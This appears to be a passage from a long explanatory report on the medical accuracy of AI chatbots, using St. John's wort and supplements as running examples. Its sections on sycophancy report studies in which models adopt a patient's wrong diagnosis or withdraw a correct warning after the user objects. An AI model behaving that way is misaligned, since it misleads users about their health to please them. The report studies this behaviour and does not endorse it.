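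Neither study counted links to companies that sell the treatment in question, but a Canadian team did so for stem cells, which private clinics sell for several conditions without good evidence that they work. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's. They tested the questions in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto to see whether location made a difference. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, 11.9% to news media, 9.7% to community organizations, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

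| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The spread is so wide that heavy use of clinic pages must be avoidable. These are counts of links, so an answer could cite a clinic and still call the treatment unproven. Snyder worries that a small link beside a claim makes the claim look settled, whether the link leads to Health Canada or to a business selling something.

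Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics that offer applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autism, although none of the questions mentioned it. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. The tactic is older than chatbots, and *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a blog post, complained that Google Search had for years placed stem cell clinics level with or above the NIH and universities. Companies that sell St. John's wort have the same reason to publish a page that matches a common question about mood, but the 23.4% figure applies only to stem cells and may be quite different for supplements.

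### Writing the answer

The model then writes the reply from the question, any stored facts and any retrieved pages. It can add a claim that isn't in its sources and still attach a link. Agnoli and colleagues used a second AI model to check 12,175 statements in the overviews against the pages they cited. It found support for 47% of them, but it was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after her child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages gave. Another 21% of all the statements were factual claims with no link.

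*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit that was not specific to health, found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, one in nine, according to Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the audit's questions were simpler and that a different AI model did the checking. But in their own data, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. Complexity alone therefore can't explain the gap between 11% and 43% unsupported, much of which probably comes from the checking method or the subject.

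An unsupported statement may still be true. In the health audit, the share of supported statements was unrelated to the answer's accuracy. The woman might follow a link, find nothing there about the pill and conclude that the chatbot had made up the warning.

Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, score the overviews against the physicians' criteria to look for errors. Where the criteria included a general check for factual errors, 93% of the overviews passed. That check misses many errors, because for 2,065 questions the physicians had also named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions contained one. An example is advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

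Omissions were far more common. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians wrote their criteria for somewhat longer replies, which may have lowered the scores. But omission is also the most likely reason the woman would miss the warning. An answer could be correct in everything it says about St. John's wort and mood and still not mention contraceptives.

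A model can also invent a source. This is a hallucination, a statement or citation without support in fact or in the source the model names. In the February 2025 test, the researchers asked each chatbot for lists of ten scientific references, and ScienceAlert reports that none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. Some references had wrong authors or broken links, and others were to papers that don't exist. A model that writes references from memory combines plausible names, titles and journals, and nothing in the process checks that the paper exists. Retrieval helps because the link comes from an actual search result, though the page may not support the sentence beside it.

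False balance is harder to spot, because each statement can have a real source. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots in the same test often gave equal standing to claims with and without a scientific basis. The material that models learn from and retrieve makes this easy to do, because a shop and a review of clinical trials may describe an herb with equal confidence, and few web pages grade the evidence as NatMed Pro and Examine do. St. John's wort has a fair number of trials behind it for mild to moderate depression and much weaker evidence for most of its other uses, but a list of its "benefits" can present them all as equally well supported. How often this happens is unclear. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives only an overall rate, which combines false balance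 with other faults.

### Training for tone, caution and referral

Developers shape how a chatbot answers before anyone uses it. After the initial training on text, people or other AI models score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI says that over two years more than 260 physicians gave feedback on its models' health answers over 600,000 times. According to the company, this feedback affected how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician and how much it simplifies its answers.

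Such training can make a model cautious in the wrong places. It can leave a dangerous plan unchallenged, or end every reply with advice to see a doctor, so that readers can't tell which warnings matter. Google's overviews seem to do well in emergencies. Agnoli and colleagues found that they advised care with appropriate urgency for 95% of 413 emergency questions. In the earlier study by Hu and colleagues, only 11% of overviews on pregnancy and baby care included any caution such as "consult a doctor". Many everyday questions don't need one. The woman's non-emergency question does, because a mistake could lead to an unplanned pregnancy and a pharmacist could answer it in a couple of minutes.

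### Sycophancy

People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so training on ratings can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model read the symptoms and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models moved the patient's diagnosis to first place in 23% of conversations. When the simulated patient claimed to have a rare condition that doctors had dismissed, they did so in 43%. Real users who have felt dismissed by a provider may well say something similar.

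The October 2026 study included the models then free to Claude and ChatGPT users. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a made-up disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, accepted it in half.

But a model can abandon its answer without adopting the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations in which the patient raised a plausible alternative, usually to a third disease. Across the models, patients who voiced doubt without naming a disease caused more changes than most of the patients who argued for one. The models seem to react to disagreement itself. However, difficult diagnoses leave much more room for honest doubt than a well-documented interaction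 does.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models in 1.2 million trials. Their test is closer to the woman's situation because it used 500 factual questions from NIH websites. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it was part of the first question, and switched to it 7% of the time when the user objected to a correct answer. The rate after an objection ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14% for a version of DeepSeek's R1. The order may have a different effect in other models, since Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study of three closed models found more sycophancy when the false claim came first.

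The woman might reply to a correct warning by saying that her friend takes both and is fine. If she added that she was a medical student, the odds of a wrong answer would roughly double, judging by these five models. Citing an invented article made the models more likely to go along with a false claim if it came in the first question, but less likely if it came after they had answered, apparently because they then examined the evidence more closely.

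Ping and colleagues also tested whether putting the verified answer in a model's instructions, much as retrieval would, makes the model less sycophantic. This cut sycophancy from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came in the first question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when it came as an objection. Even a chatbot that had found the correct page on St. John's wort could therefore withdraw its warning after she disagreed.

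## How medical accuracy is tested, and how current models score

Researchers test medical answers in four main ways. They set exam questions, score a chatbot's reply against a list of criteria, ask physicians to compare the reply with one written by another physician, or describe a patient and check the chatbot's advice against the action experts have already agreed is right. A chatbot can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, as ChatGPT did within four months in 2026.

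### Exam questions

The best-known exam-based test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In September 2026, Darwin became the first model to answer every question correctly, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Darwin's maker, OpenEvidence, builds AI models for clinicians.

Exam questions are a good test of whether a model knows established facts, but they can no longer distinguish the best models from each other. They also supply all the relevant facts and list the correct answer among the options. A model that would pick "makes the pill less effective" from a list of five could still fail to mention it to a woman who asks about St. John's wort.

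### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, a set of conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, tests models' replies in ordinary prose. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. A second AI model then checks the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, each worth points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

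A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or as little as minus 10 if it describes something harmful. The score for one reply is:

Score = points for all the criteria that the reply meets ÷ all the positive points available

The model's overall score is the average across conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose the woman writes that she takes the pill, has been feeling low and wonders whether St. John's wort would help. The reply describes the trials correctly and tells her to see a doctor if her mood gets worse, but it recommends the herb without a word about contraception. An invented rubric might score it like this:

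| Criterion | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Says that trials support the herb for mild to moderate depression | +5 | +5 |
| Warns that the herb can make the pill less effective | +10 | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the low mood lasts or gets worse | +3 | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 |
| Recommends the herb without mentioning the pill | −6 | −6 |

The reply scores 4 out of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Adding one sentence about the pill would raise the score to 100%, because the reply would gain ten points and no longer lose six.

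The score depends heavily on which criteria the physicians thought to include. Without the last line of the rubric, the same reply would score 50%. Without either line about the pill, it would score 100%. Points earned on one criterion can also offset points lost on another, so two replies with the same score may differ in how dangerous they are. Some criteria are also open to interpretation. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care". On HealthBench, an AI model judges whether a reply meets each criterion.

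Longer replies have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI takes points off replies of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On HealthBench the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters, so a model whose replies average 3,000 characters loses about six points.

### The latest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares five of the company's models after this adjustment:

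| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 37 on HealthBench Hard, which consists of especially difficult conversations, and 96 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the version is named. Neither score is the percentage of replies that are correct or safe.

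Scores on the original HealthBench have nearly stopped rising. In 2025 OpenAI reported scores, unadjusted for length, of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for the newer o3. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences between good models mostly reflect inconsistent scoring, and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

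HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, uses questions from clinicians. OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525, according to *MDIA* (2026). About a third come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). A model would presumably do better on a clinician's everyday questions than its score suggests. It might do worse with patients, who don't know which details to include.

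Many people also use weaker models than the one at the top of the table. GPT-5.6 Luna, which free ChatGPT users had in October 2026, scores nine points below GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, but only 2.5 points below it on HealthBench. Scores also depend on how long a model is set to reason before it replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that the lowest settings account for the vast majority of use, so a score from a run with more reasoning would overstate what most people get.

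OpenAI wrote both tests, supplies the AI grader and sells the models. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a test's provider also sells models, and says scores like these can't replace clinical trials or studies of patient outcomes.

### Comparison with physicians' answers

In June 2026 OpenAI published a test in which physicians answered a representative set of conversations about health. They could take as long as they liked and search the web, but they could not use AI. A panel of other physicians then rated their answers alongside those of several models, 3,500 responses in all, on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been available to free users since May, above both the physicians and the older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign, failed to ask for context it needed,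 or ignored how health care works where the user lives.

This is better evidence than a rubric score because physicians judged the replies and had a human standard to compare them with. But OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the study. It didn't state in its announcement how often the physicians or the model gave dangerous advice, or whether the panel knew which replies came from a model. The task was also unusual for the physicians, who in a clinic would ask questions and examine the patient before giving an opinion.

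Stanford HAI's *MedArena* describes a comparison in which a clinician types in a question, sees replies from two randomly chosen models and picks the better one. This ranks the models on questions that clinicians actually have, but the clinician's choice won't reveal a warning that both replies left out.

OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check ChatGPT's health replies in live use for possible factual errors. It reported that the share with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. Even 0.029% would mean about 290,000 flagged replies in every billion. The monitors look for factual problems, so they would probably miss omissions.

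### MAI-DxO, a specialized diagnostic system

Microsoft built its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) only to diagnose. It simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and check each other's reasoning. The system works through a case step by step, requesting information and tests, and weighs each test's cost against what it might reveal.

Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The system scored 80% on cases from American emergency admissions, compared with 47% for the physicians.

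The physicians were at a disadvantage on the journal cases. 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The evaluation was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

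Much of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability seems to come from the underlying language model. In an earlier version of the study, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% by itself and MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*. A general model can therefore diagnose well if it can request test results as it goes, but someone using ChatGPT at home usually has few results to give it. Diagnosing a rare disease also differs from deciding whether a particular person can safely take an herb.

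### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT's worst result of the year came from a test of triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 short patient cases across 21 specialties. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, which produced 960 replies. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as having no insurance.

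In results published in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, 2026, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising less urgency than the case needed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that ChatGPT Health did well with textbook emergencies such as stroke, but that in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its alerts for a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves. OpenAI's June announcement lists better recognition of urgent cases among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant, but doesn't mention this study.

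The researchers used an unusual format in which ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. They also told it to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% under-triage rate to four vignettes, the only ones for which the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In each pair, one vignette includes measurements and the other gives only symptoms and history. Each vignette had 16 versions, for a total of 64 replies. ChatGPT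 Health under-triaged in 33 of them, including 28 about asthma.

To see how much the format mattered, the team gave all 60 vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others described the same facts the way a patient might.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
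|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the models' poor performance on having to answer with a letter. In one experiment, with an asthma case the team created, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, yet it recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose replies. With the original vignettes, however, models under-triaged more often in prose than when choosing a letter. The team therefore withdrew its general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

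Every miss behind the 50% in the table was advice to get care the same day, so the figure does not confirm the original result. The scale has no step between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the AI judges that converted prose into letters recorded this advice as the less urgent option. The advice in many replies also depended on something the patient had to check. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said to test glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose replies to messages in a patient's style set conditions like this. Another measure of the same replies found that 37% asked the patient a question, which the patient cannot answer in a single-message test.

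A physician who reviewed 23 prose replies, mostly to hard cases, rated 20 of them safe. The physician also disagreed with the emergency label on the asthma vignettes. In the version without measurements, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette, so their results don't rule out a problem with it. In every format, the models they tested usually advised less than emergency care for the asthma vignette without measurements, and ChatGPT Health did the same in 15 of 16 versions. Either these systems regularly underrate that kind of attack or the label is too strict. The 52% figure covers only two conditions, so it is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general, but the asthma result is consistent enough to take seriously.

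A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help people spot triage mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used cases with a fixed correct answer. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

### Why the results differ

OpenAI's panel judged replies to representative conversations, most of which were presumably not emergencies. The Mount Sinai team deliberately included cases in which a delay could be fatal, but only 64 of the 960 replies were to clear emergencies, and the 33 failures were 3.4% of all replies. A chatbot could make all of those mistakes and still score higher than physicians on average, especially if the panel also credits clear and complete writing.

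The systems tested also differed. GPT-5.5 Instant came out three months after the triage study, so it may do better on the same vignettes. MAI-DxO could request more information before answering, which the triage prompt did not allow.

A high average score means that a typical reply to the woman asking about St. John's wort is probably sound, but the reply she gets could still leave out the herb's interaction with the birth control pill. These tests also don't include real patients.

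### Publication lag

By the time a test result is published, newer models have usually replaced the one tested. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced MAI-DxO's first results on June 30, 2025, nearly 16 months before the MAI-DxO paper appeared in *Science*. The February 2025 test of five chatbots came out in 2026.

Even quickly published studies can fall behind new model releases. *Nature Medicine* fast-tracked the triage study, which appeared less than two months after ChatGPT Health launched. OpenAI released a new model for free ChatGPT users the following month and another in May.

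Percentages from older models go out of date fastest. Findings about how to test, or about which kinds of question cause trouble, probably last longer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect the format effects in their study to outlast the exact rates. Newer models are likely to be better on average, since scores on HealthBench Professional rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. The mistakes that have gone can't be identified from those scores, so researchers have to repeat the asthma vignettes on a new model to find out whether it still gets them wrong.

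Published health studies have not yet tested OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The company released both on November 17, 2026, to paying and university users of ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI recommends Sol for everyday work in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so Sol is more likely than Astra to get casual questions about supplements.

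## Answers about dietary supplements

People who ask a chatbot about a supplement may want to know whether it works, how much is safe, whether it interacts with something else they take, or whether the bottle contains what the label lists. Seven studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly tested chatbots' answers about what works. Three also covered amounts, largely of nutrients in food and sports products. One included interactions but gave no separate score for them, and none reported results on product contents.

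### Whether a supplement works

The most detailed test used a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, which wrote its answers from live web searches. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked it in Japanese whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements, including turmeric, glucosamine, garlic and vitamin C, was effective against each of six conditions. The conditions were cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure, which made 180 questions. At the time, Copilot had three modes: "creative" gave longer and more exploratory answers, "precise" gave short factual ones, and "balanced" fell in between. The team put each question once to each mode between July and September 2023, for a total of 540 answers.

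Two physicians wrote the answer key from reports by Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition, which describe the trials and animal experiments on each supplement but give no overall verdict. They labeled each pair effective, uncertain or ineffective, then sorted Copilot's answers into the same three groups. An answer counted as correct if the two labels matched.

Copilot was right 36.1% of the time in creative mode and 31.7% in each of its other modes. Its overall score was 33.1%, and random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

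A random guesser would at least make mistakes in every direction, whereas Copilot's leaned heavily toward endorsing the product. The physicians judged only three of the 180 pairs effective: turmeric for joint pain, hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Each mode could therefore be right at most three times when it answered "effective". Creative mode gave that answer 53 times, balanced 86 times and precise 81 times, so at least 50, 83 and 78 of those answers were wrong. In total, at least 211 of 220 endorsements (96%) contradicted the key. The same calculation works for each condition:

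| Condition | Supplements judged effective (of 30) | Copilot's "effective" answers (of 90) | Wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Obesity | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Constipation | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Joint pain | 2 | 29 | 23 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 55 | 52 |

An endorsement counts as wrong here even if the evidence is merely uncertain. The answer key is also strict, and doesn't rate prunes effective for constipation or garlic effective for high blood pressure, although some trials have reported benefits from both. Other physicians might have accepted more pairs of supplement and condition, but each extra pair would make at most three of Copilot's answers correct, one per mode. With ten more pairs, at least 181 of the 220 endorsements would still have been wrong.

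Copilot also worded its positive answers more firmly than its negative ones. According to Liu and colleagues, positive answers often began with "Yes", while negative ones tended to add that the supplement might still have some benefit or an indirect effect. Many replies ended by cautioning that results vary from person to person, which weakened the opening answer. Only 48.5% of replies advised the user to consult a health professional.

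The answers contained 3,081 links, and the team classed 72.7% of them as unverified. Most of these led to blogs and personal articles about health, which made up 61.4% of all links, compared with 4% for hospitals and clinics and 1.5% for government sites. The 72.7% may be too low, because the team counted the websites of food and drug manufacturers, which have products to sell, as verified. If those sites count as unverified, the share rises to about 80%. In 10% of the answers, at least one cited page did not support the claim that Copilot attached to it, usually because Copilot had described a health effect that was not on the page.

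### ChatGPT on the same questions

The same team put the 180 questions to ChatGPT, again in Japanese and with the same physicians as judges. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, report much better results:

| System | Tested | "Effective" | "Uncertain" | "Ineffective" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, creative | July–September 2023 | 53 | 85 | 42 | 36.1% |
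| Copilot, balanced | July–September 2023 | 86 | 54 | 40 | 31.7% |
| Copilot, precise | July–September 2023 | 81 | 55 | 44 | 31.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | July–September 2023 | 20 | 76 | 84 | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | September 2024 | 18 | 68 | 94 | 58.9% |

Copilot also ran on GPT-4 in 2023, so the underlying model probably doesn't explain the gap of about 20 points. Web search is a more likely cause. ChatGPT answered from its training, while Copilot repeated claims from the blogs it found, often without weighing them against anything else. Microsoft's instructions to the model may also have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of web search.

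Part of ChatGPT's advantage came from answering "ineffective" more often, since the answer key contains so few effective pairs. This is clearest for constipation, where the number of correct answers equals the number of "ineffective" answers in all five sets (5, 3 and 9 for Copilot, 13 and 14 for ChatGPT). The physicians therefore seem to have labeled all 30 supplements ineffective for constipation. Answering "ineffective" every time would have scored 100% on that condition, compared with 47% for GPT-4o.

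At least 58% of Copilot's errors were false endorsements, compared with about a fifth of ChatGPT's. Most of ChatGPT's errors (46 of 74 for GPT-4o and 45 of 80 for GPT-4) were "uncertain" answers about supplements that the physicians had judged ineffective. 82.5% of ChatGPT's answers contained a phrase such as "may help". Such wording is less misleading than a flat yes, but a shopper could easily take it as a reason to buy.

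ChatGPT recommended seeing a professional in 93% of its answers, nearly twice Copilot's rate. Of the 24 ChatGPT answers without this advice, 12 were about obesity and 10 about constipation. Liu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's answers are less cautious about conditions that aren't life-threatening. If so, this is a risk for people asking about weight loss, because weight-loss products are among the supplements in which the FDA most often finds undeclared drugs.

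ChatGPT sometimes answered the question correctly but added a doubtful claim about something else. In the researchers' example, it said in a reply about diabetes that DHA and EPA, the omega-3 fats in fish oil, may reduce cardiovascular risk. The researchers marked this claim as false because they saw no evidence for it, but the evidence is mixed. A large 2018 trial of high-dose prescription EPA found fewer heart attacks and strokes among high-risk patients, while trials of ordinary fish oil have mostly shown little benefit. A chatbot's score on supplements therefore depends partly on how graders judge disputed claims.

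### Nutrition and sport

The February 2025 test of five chatbots, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, covered nutrition and athletic performance and produced 250 answers. According to BMJ Group, experts rated an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%.

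Nutrition did worst on the standardized scores reported by CIDRAP, where higher means worse. It scored +4.35, compared with +3.74 for athletic performance, +1.25 for stem cells, −2.12 for cancer and −2.57 for vaccines. Copilot had also endorsed supplements less often for cancer than for any other condition. A plausible reason is that health authorities publish a great deal about cancer and vaccines, while much of the web's material on diet and supplements comes from enthusiasts and sellers.

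The main objection to the 49.6% figure is that the researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday questions. Still, some of the example questions in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) are ones people do ask, such as "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The second assumes that a healthy person needs supplements, and a good answer would challenge that.

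The objection applies less to the ranking of subjects, since the researchers took the same approach to all five. But they asked only ten questions per subject, so two or three unusually leading ones about nutrition could have changed that subject's score considerably. The models were also old. Hedrih lists ChatGPT's version as 3.5, from November 2022, more than two years before the researchers tested it.

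In an earlier test, chatbots answered most multiple-choice questions about sports nutrition correctly but left out much of the published guidance when answering open questions. *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)* (Solomon and Laye, 2025) tested six models in October 2024 on 111 multiple-choice questions in the style of a certification exam. It also used open questions, such as what the guidelines recommend for a marathon, and scored the replies by how much of the published guidance they contained. Scores ranged from 61% to 89% on the exam, and from 31% (Claude 3 Haiku) to 74% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the open questions.

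Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best exam score, 89%, but scored only 39% on short open questions. It scored about 60% when a long prompt described the runner, told it to act as a dietitian and asked for published evidence. The long prompt made little difference to ChatGPT's or Gemini's scores. Every model except GPT-4o scored poorly on supplements for race day. The guidelines suggest considering caffeine or nitrate, so a low score there meant that the reply didn't cover this advice, not necessarily that it recommended anything harmful.

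### How much is safe

The tests of 2026 models provide more information about amounts. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* (Sun, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots between April 10 and 14, 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao Seed 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The questions were about an invented runner, a 39-year-old woman who weighs 58 kilograms and hopes to finish a marathon in four hours. Each chatbot answered each of 15 questions ten times, for a total of 750 answers, which showed how much the advice varied between attempts.

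The reviewers found no clear violations of scientific consensus in the answers about choosing supplements. Recommended caffeine doses ranged from 1 to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For this runner, that is 58 to 348 milligrams, or about half a cup of coffee to nearly four cups. The best evidence supports 3 to 6 milligrams per kilogram, so the lowest doses might do little for her, but none was dangerous in itself.

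Advice about carbohydrate varied more. The researchers used 30 to 90 grams an hour as a reasonable range during the race, and the ten answers from each chatbot covered these amounts:

| Chatbot | Carbohydrate per hour |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 50–60 g |
| ChatGPT | 30–90 g |
| Claude | 30–90 g |
| DeepSeek | 15–120 g |
| Doubao | 5–145 g |

One Doubao answer set a target of 115 to 145 grams of carbohydrate an hour, but its schedule of energy gels would supply only about 40. DeepSeek's sodium figures ranged from 200 to 3,000 milligrams, apparently because one answer gave a total for the whole race and others gave an hourly amount. A runner would probably notice that 3,000 milligrams an hour was wrong, but mistakes about units are harder to notice on a bottle of pills. For example, vitamin D labels may use micrograms or international units, and confusing the two changes the dose by a factor of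 40.

The chatbots also differed on whether to try a new supplement for the first time on race day. The usual advice is to test it in training first. Doubao followed this advice in all ten answers, Claude and Gemini in nine each, ChatGPT in eight and DeepSeek in five. These counts depend somewhat on the reviewer, since two outside experts who checked the grading each disagreed with Sun and colleagues on 15% to 20% of the judgments about scientific accuracy.

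A second test from 2026 found more serious problems in answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, which often require supplements. Vegans, for example, need vitamin B12 from pills or fortified foods because plants don't reliably supply it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, put 58 questions about both diets to five chatbots (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao) between May 20 and 27, 2026. Five raters with clinical nutrition training, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, judged 47 of the 290 answers (16%) potentially harmful.

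All 47 flagged answers were to 14 of the 58 questions. The raters flagged two thirds of the answers to those 14, including Doubao's answers to all 14, Gemini's to 12, Copilot's to 8, ChatGPT's to 7 and DeepSeek's to 6, although no difference between any two chatbots was statistically significant. The overall rate of 16% is therefore a poor estimate of almost any user's risk. A user would probably get a safe answer to a general question about plant protein, but would more likely than not get a bad answer to one of the 14 difficult questions.

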